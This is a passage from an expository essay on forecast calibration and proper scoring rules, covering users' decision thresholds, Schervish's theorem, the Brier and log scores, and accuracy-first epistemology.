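A forecaster can let users down by knowing little or by stating the wrong numbers. To separate the two, we can plot the user's payoff against the probability of rain, v. For a given action a, the expected payoff is a straight line that runs from u(a, 0) at v = 0 to u(a, 1) at v = 1. Each action has its own line, and the best expected payoff at v is the height of whichever line is highest there. Call this height φ(v). For the umbrella carrier,

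φ(v) = max(v − 1, −3v).

| Probability of rain v | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry: v − 1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Leave: −3v | 0 | −0.6 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −3 |
| φ(v) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

The graph of φ is a lopsided V. It drops steeply from 0 to −0.75 at the action threshold, where the user is worst off, and then climbs more gently back to 0.

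The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so φ is *convex*: a straight line joining two points on the curve never passes below it. Information therefore can't lower the average payoff of someone who uses it properly. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the carrier learns to tell days with a 20% chance of rain from days with an 80% chance. The average payoff rises from φ(0.5) = −0.5 to −0.4, the midpoint of φ(0.2) and φ(0.8). Learning to tell 40% days from 60% days would not have raised it, because the carrier takes the umbrella on both. In the number-naming task, φ(v) = 1 − v(1 − v) has no straight stretches, so any information that changes the probabilities raises the average payoff.

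### Splitting the payoff into information and miscalibration

On the days with forecast p, the user takes the best response to p. Call this action a. What the user actually earns is the height of a's line at p̂, and another line may be higher there. The shortfall is

d(p̂, p) = φ(p̂) − [p̂ · u(a, 1) + (1 − p̂) · u(a, 0)].

Rearranging this and averaging over all days gives

average payoff = mean of φ(p̂) − mean of d(p̂, p).

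The first term measures information. It depends only on how the forecaster sorts the days into groups, and it equals what the user would earn from the recalibrated forecasts. The second term is what the user loses by taking the forecasts at face value. It is never negative, because φ(p̂) is the height of the highest line at p̂. Gopalan and Hu derive the same split by writing a's line as the tangent to φ at p. The shortfall is then the gap between a convex curve and its tangent, called a Bregman divergence.

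For the umbrella carrier, the shortfall is zero when p and p̂ are on the same side of 1/4, and 4 × |p̂ − 1/4| when they are on opposite sides. If it rains on 20% of the days in some group, a forecast of 26% lowers the carrier's payoff by 0.2 per day. A forecast of 90% lowers it by the same amount, because it leads to the same wrong action.

In the number-naming task the shortfall is (p − p̂)². The payoff there is 1 minus the squared error, so the split also applies to the Brier score:

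Brier score = mean of (p − p̂)² + mean of p̂(1 − p̂).

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule splits in this way, extending a result by DeGroot and Fienberg from two possible outcomes to any finite number. Meteorologists call the first part reliability, and machine learning papers such as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) call the second part refinement error.

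Recalibration removes the first part but can't reduce the second. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which the event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half, and the forecast is always 50%. The forecast is already calibrated, so recalibration leaves it unchanged. Its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from treating the two kinds of case alike. Forecasting 90% and 10% in the respective cases would lower the score to 0.09. If the event is rain, the umbrella carrier averages −0.5 with the constant forecast and would average −0.2 with the better forecasts.

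### Three forecasters

Suppose it rains with frequency 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the other half. Forecaster A can tell the two kinds of day apart, but forecasts 40% and 60%, which are too close to 50%. Forecaster B always forecasts 50%. Forecaster C forecasts 20% and 80%, which are A's forecasts after recalibration. Hu and Wu use A and C to show that the usual measure of miscalibration, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), can overstate the harm to a user. ECE is the average absolute gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. The second user in the table earns 1 for each correct yes/no call and 0 for each wrong one.

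| | A (40%, 60%) | B (50%) | C (20%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Umbrella carrier's average payoff | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Yes/no caller's average payoff | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The yes/no caller loses nothing by trusting A, because 40% and 20% both lead to "no", and 60% and 80% both lead to "yes". This user expects to be right 60% of the time and is actually right 80% of the time.

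The umbrella carrier's payoff is −0.5 with either A or B. A's information allows a payoff of −0.4, but the carrier loses another 0.1 by taking the umbrella on days when the chance of rain is really 20%. B's information allows only −0.5, and the carrier loses nothing to miscalibration. A carrier who had A's record could correct the forecasts and get −0.4, but no correction to B's forecasts would help.

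Nobody does worse with A than with B. A user of B takes the same action every day, the best response to 50%. A user of A switches to another action only if A's forecast makes it look better. Suppose some action is no better than the usual one at 50% but is better at 60%. Its advantage is linear in the probability, so it is even larger at 80%, the actual frequency on the days when A says 60%. The same reasoning applies to the days when A says 40%. Users of A therefore never have external regret, although A is miscalibrated, so a lack of external regret doesn't guarantee calibration.

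The argument works for any forecaster whose forecasts lie between the base rate and the true frequencies, but not for one who exaggerates. Suppose a fourth forecaster sorts the days as A does but says 0% and 100%. This forecaster has the same ECE as A, 0.2, and the same Brier score, 0.20. The umbrella carrier does better with this forecaster than with A, earning −0.4. But a user who loses 1 by acting needlessly and 9 by failing to act when needed has a threshold of 10%. This user averages −0.5 with A or B, by acting every day, and −1.0 with the fourth forecaster, by doing nothing on the "0%" days. Although A and the fourth forecaster have the same information and scores, only the fourth can leave a user worse off than the constant forecast would.

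Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give another example of a miscalibrated forecaster who is at least as good as a constant 50% for every user. It rains half the time, and on 99% of days the forecaster correctly says 0% or 100%. On the other 1%, the forecaster says 49% when the frequency is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. They also say that some users would do worse than with a constant 50% if the forecaster said 1% on days that always stay dry and 99% on days that always turn out wet. This is a mistake, because these forecasts lie between the base rate and the true frequencies, as A's do.

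### Which forecaster is better for everyone?

When two forecasters are both calibrated, only the information term matters. Everyone does at least as well with C as with B, since a user of C can ignore the forecasts and act as if they were 50%. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every user. Feng and colleagues give a version for calibrated forecasts. They compare forecasters by the average of max(t − p, 0), the amount by which the forecast p falls below a threshold t, or zero if it doesn't. If one forecaster's average is at least as high as the other's at every t, every user does at least as well with that forecaster.

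If the umbrella carrier takes the umbrella on each of Ana's and Ben's 100 days, the average payoff is −0.7. Leaving it at home on a day with forecast p changes the expected payoff by 4 × (1/4 − p), so the carrier gains by leaving it whenever p is below 1/4. The average payoff is then −0.7 plus four times the average of max(1/4 − p, 0). The average of max(1/4 − p, 0) is 0.075 for Ana and 0.04 for Ben, which gives payoffs of −0.40 and −0.54. Ben is ahead at the concert promoter's threshold of 0.6, by 0.32 to 0.30, so neither forecaster is better for every user.

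Miscalibrated forecasters are harder to rank. Bröcker notes that a score may rank either of two forecasters higher, even if one has all the information the other has, because worse calibration can outweigh better information.

A lower ECE doesn't always mean more useful forecasts either. Replacing A with B cuts the ECE from 0.2 to 0 but also the yes/no caller's payoff from 0.8 to 0.5. Replacing A with C can't lower anyone's payoff, but it requires the true frequencies, which people have to estimate in practice. Feng and colleagues tested six common recalibration methods on four language models' forecasts of the weather and Bitcoin prices. Several of the methods made the forecasts less useful for decisions in a substantial share of cases, even when they reduced the ECE.

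### Where the theorem stops

The theorem compares only rules that depend on the forecast alone. A walker who can also see the sky may have a rule that does better than the best response to the forecast.

This argument also assumes that the user wants the highest average payoff. Suppose a farmer will lose the farm if this year's losses pass a certain limit. The right action depends on both today's forecast and how much the farmer has already lost, so it may differ between two days with the same forecast. For users who dislike risk, Höltgen offers a version of the account in which forecasts are ranges instead of single numbers.

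Finally, the user's action must not affect the outcome. This condition holds for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for a hospital deciding whom to treat. Suppose a hospital treats everyone whose forecast risk of complications is 50%, and the treatment cuts that risk to 10%. The hospital's records will show complications in only 10% of these patients. Someone who "corrected" the forecast to 10% might stop the treatment, and then half of such patients would have complications.

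Höltgen's way of comparing policies can handle this because it allows a separate forecast for each action, such as the risk with treatment and the risk without it. But the calibration of such forecasts is harder to check than that of a rain forecast, because nobody sees what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, or to an untreated patient with it.

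## How a scoring rule averages over many users' decisions

A weather service with millions of users can't work out what each of them gained or lost by following its forecasts, so it usually publishes a single score, such as the Brier score. This score still reflects users' payoffs. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, every score that rewards honest forecasting is a weighted total of the losses of users who act at different probability thresholds. The scores differ only in how much weight they give each threshold.

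### Scores that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* sets a penalty for each combination of forecast and outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is b but can announce any number p. The rule is *proper* if announcing p = b minimizes the forecaster's expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other announcement does.

The most obvious penalty, the distance |p − y| between forecast and outcome, is not proper. Its expected value is

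b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p.

The expected penalty keeps falling as p falls to 0 if b is below 1/2, and as p rises to 1 if b is above 1/2. If Ana believes the chance of rain is 10%, her expected penalty is 0.18 for announcing 10% and 0.10 for announcing 0%. A service that paid its forecasters this way would soon publish little except 0% and 100%, and the raisin grower would never hear about a 10% chance.

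Levinstein (2017) gives a stranger example in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total distance of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball comes out. A person who gives each colour a probability of 0, and so is certain that no ball will be drawn, has a total distance of only 1.

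The Brier score squares the distance between the announced probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If a forecaster believes the probability is b, announcing p instead raises the expected penalty by (p − b)². Only announcing b minimizes the expected penalty, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

### Scoring a forecaster by a user's payoff

Giving the forecaster the same payoff as a user also produces a proper score. For example, Ana could receive whatever the umbrella carrier receives from acting on her forecast.

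| Ana's forecast | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less (the carrier leaves the umbrella) | −3 | 0 |
| Above 25% (the carrier takes it) | 0 | −1 |

Ana can't expect to gain by lying, because no false forecast can lead the carrier to an action that she thinks is better than the one her honest forecast would lead to. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) shows that the same construction works for virtually any decision task. If a(p) is the best response to forecast p, the score is u(a(p), y), the payoff of that action when the outcome is y. A forecaster who believes b but announces p expects the payoff of a(p) at probability b, which can't exceed that of a(b).

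The score in the table is proper but not strictly proper. Ana can't gain by lying, but she gets the same payoff for announcing 30% as for announcing 95%, so she has no reason to report her exact probability.

Conversely, every proper scoring rule gives the payoff from best-responding in some decision task. Wu (2025) proves this in one step in *Trustworthy AI*. Given a proper scoring rule, take the task in which the action is to name a forecast and the payoff is the score. Because the rule is proper, the best response to a forecast of p is to name p, so the payoff from best-responding is the score itself. The number-naming task is an example in which the score is the Brier score. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) note in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* that the correspondence also holds if we limit both payoffs and scores to the range from 0 to 1.

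This shows that every proper score is the payoff of some person, but one whose job is to state numbers, which is not typical of people who use forecasts. Schervish's theorem relates the same scores to ordinary choices between two actions.

### Reducing a choice to a threshold and a stake

Levinstein presents the theorem starting with a single user who chooses between two actions. For each outcome, Levinstein subtracts the loss that the user would suffer even with the better action, since no forecast could have prevented it. Two losses remain, one from acting needlessly and one from failing to act when the event happens. Their sum is the *stake*, W. The threshold q is the share of the stake that comes from acting needlessly, so the two losses are qW and (1 − q)W.

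| User | Loss from acting needlessly | Loss from failing to act | Stake W | Threshold q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella carrier | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Concert promoter | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3/5 |
| Cost-loss user | C | L − C | L | C/L |

A user who acts whenever the forecast p is above q therefore loses

- (1 − q)W if the event happens and p ≤ q,
- qW if it doesn't happen and p > q,
- nothing otherwise.

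The scheme also covers users with more than two actions. Suppose a walker loses 5 in rain with no gear, 1 in any weather with a raincoat, and 2 on a dry day with both a raincoat and an umbrella, and otherwise loses nothing. The walker should take the raincoat when the chance of rain is above 20% and add the umbrella when it is above 50%. The walker's losses equal the combined losses of two people, one deciding whether to take a raincoat, with a threshold of 20% and a stake of 5, and the other deciding whether to take an umbrella, with a threshold of 50% and a stake of 2.

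### Adding up the thresholds

Now suppose we don't know which decision a forecast will be used for. Levinstein imagines Alice, who has an equal chance of facing either of two choices. One has a threshold of 1/2 and a stake of 1, and the other has a threshold of 2/3 and a stake of 15. Her expected loss weights each choice by its probability times its stake, which is 0.5 for the first and 7.5 for the second. Being on the right side of 2/3 therefore matters 15 times as much to her as being on the right side of 1/2.

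If she could face any threshold between 0 and 1, a function m(q) replaces these two weights. It is the probability density of facing threshold q, multiplied by the expected stake at that threshold. For a forecaster with many users, we can read m(q) as the density of users at threshold q multiplied by their average stake.

If it rains, everyone with a threshold of p or higher has failed to act, and loses 1 − q per unit of stake. Adding up these losses gives the penalty for a forecast of p when the event happens:

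g₁(p) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq.

If it stays dry, everyone with a threshold below p has acted needlessly, and loses q per unit of stake:

g₀(p) = ∫₀ᵖ q m(q) dq.

Schervish's theorem is that any such pair of penalties is a proper scoring rule, and that every proper scoring rule has this form, apart from constants and some technical exceptions. Such a rule is strictly proper if m(q) is positive almost everywhere. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits the original version to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and the general one to Schervish.

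These penalties are proper because announcing p when you believe b never lowers any user's expected loss. It changes the actions only of users whose thresholds q lie between p and b. By your own belief, each of them now chooses the worse action and loses an expected |b − q| per unit of stake. If there are any such users, the total expected loss rises.

For the other direction, *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth scores. If a score is proper, the expected penalty b·g₁(p) + (1 − b)·g₀(p) is lowest at p = b, so its slope there is zero. Writing p for both numbers,

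p·g₁′(p) + (1 − p)·g₀′(p) = 0,

which rearranges to

g₀′(p)/p = −g₁′(p)/(1 − p).

We write m(p) for this common value. Integrating g₀′(p) = p·m(p) and g₁′(p) = −(1 − p)·m(p) gives back the two formulas above. For any smooth proper score, dividing the slope of the dry-day penalty by p gives the score's weights.

The score |p − y| fails the test, so no population of users has the losses it assigns. Its penalty is p on a dry day and 1 − p on a rainy day, which makes the two sides of the equation 1/p and 1/(1 − p), and these are equal only at p = 1/2.

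We can keep either penalty if we change the other. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves that practically any penalty that never rises with p can be the penalty for rain in some proper rule. If we keep 1 − p for rainy days, the weight must be m(q) = 1/(1 − q), and integrating gives a dry-day penalty of −ln(1 − p) − p, where ln is the natural logarithm. With this pair of penalties, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe.

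### The weights behind familiar scores

**Equal weight on every threshold** gives the Brier score. With m(q) = 2,

g₁(p) = ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − q) dq = (1 − p)² and g₀(p) = ∫₀ᵖ 2q dq = p².

Any other constant c gives c/2 times the Brier score, which ranks forecasters in the same way.

Levinstein describes a bet that fits these weights exactly. Someone offers you a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. If you trust a forecast of 70%, you buy the ticket at any price below $1.40. On a dry day, you have a 70% chance of having bought it, at an average price of $0.70, so your expected loss is $0.49. On a rainy day, you have a 30% chance of having turned down a ticket that would have earned you $0.30 on average, so your expected loss is $0.09. These losses equal the Brier penalties for a 70% forecast.

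**More weight near 0 and 1** gives the logarithmic score, or log score. With m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)),

g₁(p) = ∫ₚ¹ (1/q) dq = −ln p and g₀(p) = ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − q) dq = −ln(1 − p).

The weight splits into 1/q + 1/(1 − q), so the users can be pictured as two groups, each with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone in the first group loses 1 by acting needlessly, so at a threshold of q their stake is 1/q. A member with a threshold of 1% loses 99 by failing to act, and one with a threshold of 0.1% loses 999. Everyone in the second group loses 1 by failing to act, and as the threshold approaches 1, their losses from acting needlessly grow in the same way.

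**More weight near 1/2** gives the spherical score. Its penalty is 1 − r/√(p² + (1 − p)²), where r is the probability given to what happened, and its weight is m(q) = 1/(2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2). The table compares the three scores. Weights are comparable only within a row, because multiplying a whole row by a constant would not change any ranking. The weights above 50% mirror those below.

| Threshold | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
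|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 1,001 | 101 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Spherical | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

**Putting all the weight at 1/2** gives the error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy. The score then reflects only a user with a threshold of 50%, who loses 1 for each wrong call, whether a false alarm or a miss. Accuracy is therefore a proper score, though not a strictly proper one. This user would have done better by never predicting a tornado than by following Finley's forecasts, but hardly anyone loses as much by sheltering needlessly as by being caught in a tornado.

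We can also put the weight around some other threshold. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, use a family of weights of the form q^(α−1)(1 − q)^(β−1), which includes the Brier score (α = β = 1) and the log score (α = β = 0). Raising α and β in a fixed ratio concentrates the weight around α/(α + β). With α = 30 and β = 90, nearly all of it lies close to 25%, so the score is almost the umbrella carrier's loss. The score is still strictly proper, but a forecaster who always said 85% would score practically the same as one who always said 50%.

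### House fires and picnics

Levinstein uses two everyday cases to show which weights suit which decisions. The first is the risk that a house will burn down in the next year. A homeowner would pay much more for insurance at a risk of 1% than at 0.01%, so a useful score should treat those forecasts very differently. Under the Brier score, forecasting 0.01% when the true risk is 1% raises the expected penalty by about 0.0001, the same as forecasting 51% when the true risk is 50%. Under the log score, the first mistake is about 180 times as bad as the second.

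The log score isn't a perfect fit either. Levinstein would treat risks of one in a million and one in ten million alike, as too small to act on, so the ideal weight for house fires would rise as the probability falls towards zero and then drop at the smallest probabilities, whereas the log weight keeps rising. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the log weight has no finite total, and a forecaster who says 0% before an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

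In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten objected, in a passage quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, that the log score treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin" if it then occurs. This penalty reversed a ranking in the solar flare contest. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but their log score was infinite, against 0.587 for Trinity. An infinite penalty is still right for some users. Merkle and Steyvers mention gamblers who value money by its logarithm, so that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. If such a gambler bets everything on a forecast of 100% and the event doesn't happen, no later success can make up for the loss.

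Levinstein's second case is rain. Decisions such as whether to cancel a picnic or buy baseball tickets in advance mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not, and Levinstein doubts that any personal decision would depend on whether the chance of rain was above or below 5%. The spherical score suits someone who makes decisions like these. It would suit a public weather service less well, because the service also has users like the raisin grower, whose decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 3%.

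### Ana and Ben again

Ana and Ben are both calibrated and have the same Brier score, but other proper scores separate them. Lower numbers are better.

| | Almanac | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Log score | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.522 |
| Spherical score | 0.238 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| Error rate | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.220 |

Users with thresholds between 10% and about 37% lose less with Ana, and those with thresholds between 37% and 70% lose less with Ben. Everyone else does equally well with either. When every threshold has the same weight, Ana's advantage over the lower range equals Ben's over the upper one. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 10%, so Ana scores better. The spherical score and the error rate give more weight to thresholds around 50%, so Ben scores better.

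### Calibration and sharpness, added up over users

Each user's payoff splits into a part that depends on information and a part lost to miscalibration. A proper score adds up the losses of many users, so it splits the same way.

Take the days with forecast p, on which it rains with frequency p̂. Only users with thresholds between p and p̂ are misled, and each loses |p̂ − q| per unit of stake. With the Brier weight of 2, their losses add up to

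∫ 2|p̂ − q| dq = (p − p̂)²,

where q runs over the thresholds between p and p̂. This is the calibration part of the Brier score. The other part, p̂(1 − p̂), is what all the users together would still lose if they acted on the recalibrated forecast. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders was the first to divide the Brier score in this way, according to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026). So his division is the general split of payoff, applied to a population with equal weight at every threshold. With the log weight, the calibration part becomes

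p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)),

which statisticians know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Meteorologists often divide the second part again, writing its average as the *uncertainty* minus the *resolution*. The uncertainty is the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, and the resolution is the variance of p̂. For Ana and Ben, the uncertainty is 0.21, the almanac's score, and the resolution is 0.04 for each, so both score 0.17. For calibrated forecasters like these, resolution measures sharpness.

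Dimitriadis and colleagues did the same for the solar flare forecasts, where the uncertainty was 0.211.

| | Lost to miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 |

The Trinity forecasts contained more information than the Koreans' but were less well calibrated. If users could have recalibrated both sets perfectly, the Brier scores would have been about 0.159 for Trinity and 0.176 for the Koreans, reversing the ranking. These scores are a best case because the corrections are based on the same outcomes used to calculate the scores.

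### Choosing whose decisions count

Choosing a score means choosing how much each user's decisions count, even if the score weights every threshold equally. All the cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected were 0.125 or lower, and the Brier score gives only an eighth of its weight to thresholds in that range. If a service's users were mostly fruit growers, airlines and road gritters, its Brier score would mainly reflect other people's decisions. An evaluator who knows the range of users' thresholds can set the weight to zero outside it.

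The number of users and the size of their stakes also matter. Over the 100 days, one umbrella carrier and one concert promoter lose a combined 100 with Ana and 104 with Ben. If a second promoter with the same payoffs moves to town, the totals become 160 and 154, and Ben becomes the better forecaster for the town. Doubling the first promoter's losses would have the same effect, so a score doesn't show whether it reflects many users with small stakes or a few with large ones.

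Averaging over different people's decisions requires a way to compare their losses, such as a walker getting soaked and a promoter losing an evening's business. Measuring both in money is one way, but it counts a dollar lost by a struggling farmer the same as a dollar lost by an airline. Levinstein avoids this difficulty by averaging over decisions that a single person might face.

The averaging also assumes that the thresholds people face are unrelated to the outcome. If the seller of the $2 tickets uses the rain radar to set prices, the buyer's losses will no longer match the Brier score.

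The choice of score can change the ranking of real forecasters, even between the two most popular scores, Brier and log. Merkle and Steyvers used both to rank ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. One forecaster came third on the Brier score and last on the log score, because they often gave extreme probabilities, some of which were wrong. This result conflicts with an older view, which Merkle and Steyvers quote from a 1970 study by Staël von Holstein, that different scores lead to essentially the same rankings. Ten people and 21 events are too few, however, to show how much rankings usually differ between scores.

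If one set of forecasts does at least as well as another at every threshold, as the American solar flare forecasts did against the Korean ones, no choice of weights can give it a worse average score.

Weights can also affect which information is worth getting. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice thinks her baseball team has a 50% chance of winning tonight. She can look up who is pitching, which will move her probability to 75% or 25%, or she can take a one-in-five chance of learning the result. Looking up the pitcher gives her a lower expected Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.2, but a higher expected log score, 0.56 against 0.55. The pitcher's name is more useful for decisions with thresholds between about 31% and 69%, such as an even-money bet, while the chance of learning the result is more useful outside that range, such as for a bet at long odds.

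## Whether accuracy has value apart from its uses

On the account so far, Alice has reason to look up the pitcher because the answer may help her with a bet or some other decision. Some philosophers think she also has a reason unrelated to decisions, because having beliefs close to the truth is good in itself. The strictest version of this view, *accuracy-first epistemology*, holds that only accuracy makes a belief good as a belief. James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, among its best-known defenders, use it to argue for the laws of probability without appealing to bets or other practical decisions.

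### The dominance argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes the method as decision theory with states of belief in place of actions and closeness to the truth in place of payoffs. Suppose that believing a truth is worth 1, believing a falsehood is worth −2, and having no belief is worth 0. Then you should believe a claim only if your *credence* (degree of belief) in it is above 2/(1 + 2), or 67%. The umbrella carrier's threshold comes from the same kind of calculation.

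Someone who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain can lose money on a pair of bets, but it isn't obvious that this shows a fault in their beliefs. Joyce's 1998 argument is that their beliefs are needlessly far from the truth, and it depends on how we measure that distance. Under the Brier score, their total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while someone with a credence of 50% in each has a total of 0.50. These totals are the same whether it rains or not, so the second person is certain to be more accurate, and their credences *dominate* the first person's.

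A graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other shows why this happens. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent credences are the points on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both ends. A point already on the line can't get closer to one end without moving away from the other.

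If it is irrational to choose an option when another is certain to do better, then credences should obey the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti proved the mathematical result behind this argument for squared error, and Predd and colleagues extended it in 2009. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) states their theorem for any finite set of possibilities and any strictly proper score that is continuous and sums a separate penalty for each claim.

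### Why only proper scores, and which one?

Levinstein raises two difficulties for this argument. One is that it fails for some natural measures of closeness. If we use the plain distance between credence and truth, the person with two credences of 60% has a total penalty of 1 whether or not it rains. A coherent rival with a credence of a in rain has a penalty of 2(1 − a) if it rains and 2a if it doesn't. These can't both be below 1, so no coherent rival dominates. In the urn with three balls, plain distance even gives the incoherent person the lower penalty.

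Straight-line distance on the graph isn't proper either. It is the square root of the total Brier penalty, so it still ranks (0.5, 0.5) ahead of (0.6, 0.6). But someone who is 90% confident of rain and 10% confident of no rain would expect their own credences to be about 0.25 from the truth and certainty of rain to be only 0.14 from it, so they would expect to become more accurate by exaggerating. Both distances measure closeness to the truth in an ordinary sense, so someone who cares only about accuracy needs a reason to reject them.

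The other difficulty is that infinitely many scores are strictly proper. The philosophers Aaron Bronfman and Pettigrew point out that the recommended replacements for the same incoherent credences can differ from one score to another. There may be no replacement that is certain to do better on every score, so a person who hasn't settled on a score may not know what to change to. Levinstein doubts that this defeats the argument, but many accuracy-first philosophers try to avoid the problem by defending one score, usually Brier's.

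### Belief as a guide to action

Allan Gibbard argued in *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007) that a love of truth can't explain why scores should be proper, but that valuing beliefs as guides to action can. In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard discuss a score that cubes the distance between credence and truth instead of squaring it. Like the Brier score, it gives a perfect mark for certainty in the truth and a better mark for every step towards it, but it isn't proper.

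Suppose the umbrella carrier thinks the chance of rain is 20%. The expected penalty for a credence of p is then

0.2(1 − p)³ + 0.8p³,

which is lowest at p = 1/3. If the carrier could choose a credence to minimize this penalty, it would be 33%, and someone with a credence of 33% takes the umbrella, although at 20% it is better to leave it at home. Nothing in the love of truth rules out the cubed score, but a person who has to act on the resulting credence has a reason to avoid it.

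Levinstein develops this into the general view that all value ultimately comes from practical value. On this view, a score sums up the loss a person expects from a credence before knowing which decisions will depend on it. By Schervish's theorem, such a score is always proper. The right score depends on the decisions the person expects to face, and it may differ from one claim to another. More of our decisions depend on whether it will rain than on whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, so errors about rain should count for more.

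This answers both difficulties but doesn't replace Joyce's argument. Levinstein starts with a person who already has coherent credences and maximizes expected utility, and relies on the betting argument to justify that coherence. Anyone who thinks losing bets has nothing to do with the quality of beliefs will want another justification.

The pragmatist view also explains why people pay for evidence. Suppose the seller of randomly priced $2 tickets will offer Alice one on her team. Her expected Brier score is then her expected loss in dollars. Learning the pitcher's name lowers that score by 0.0625, so it is worth up to 6.25 cents to her. The one-in-five chance of learning the result is worth 5 cents. The same calculation applies to a scientist choosing between experiments.

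Asking another person for their opinion counts as an experiment too. Levinstein imagines Bob, who is always certain of the opposite of the truth. Nobody should adopt Bob's credences, but if Alice knows he is always wrong, she should be glad to hear them, because she can reverse them and be right every time. Someone's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful it is to consult them. Similarly, a miscalibrated forecaster may be more useful than the almanac to a user who can correct the forecasts.

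### Accuracy-first replies

Several philosophers have tried to justify proper scores without appealing to payoffs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* collects their proposals. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, describe three dilemmas that someone trying to minimize inaccuracy can face, and prove that only quadratic measures, the family that includes the Brier score, avoid them all. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard examine three other proposals and argue that each brings in some value besides accuracy.

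Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia argue that accuracy depends partly on ranking events correctly by probability. Suppose the ideal credences in two events are 30% and 60%. Credences of 60% and 90% seem closer to these than 90% and 60%, because they put the events in the right order, although the absolute differences add up to the same total. Requiring scores to respect this intuition helps to rule out improper scores. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard offer a competing intuition. Of three events that all happen, one weather channel gives probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, and another gives 100%, 100% and 10%. They would watch the second channel, but the first has the better (lower) Brier total, 0.77 against 0.81. Intuitions about closeness seem too unreliable to decide which scores to rule out.

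Joyce later proposed, in 2009, that a rational person shouldn't expect any other set of credences to be more accurate than their own. A credence of 1/6 in each face of a fair die is surely rational. But under the cubed score, someone with those credences would expect to be more accurate with about 31% in each face, which adds up to 185%. Joyce therefore rejects the score. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that Joyce is then valuing coherence or self-trust for its own sake, so accuracy is no longer the only good.

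Pettigrew's proposal measures accuracy partly by how close credences are to their recalibrated version, and partly by how close that version is to the truth. Together with some other conditions, this leaves only strictly proper scores. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object with the case of Bonnie and Clyde, who have two toadstools, the first wholesome and the second not. Bonnie is 50% confident that each is wholesome, which makes her calibrated. Clyde's credences are 90% and 20%. He isn't calibrated, but his total Brier penalty is 0.05 and hers is 0.50. If only accuracy matters, it is unclear why calibration should matter separately. The payoff view doesn't need to value calibration separately, because it counts miscalibration only as a source of lost payoff.

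These objections show that closeness to the truth, as we ordinarily understand it, doesn't single out proper scores. They don't show that every justification must be practical, since a philosopher could accept coherence as a second epistemic value and still refuse to appeal to the decisions people make with predictions.

### Can accuracy be a number without preferences?

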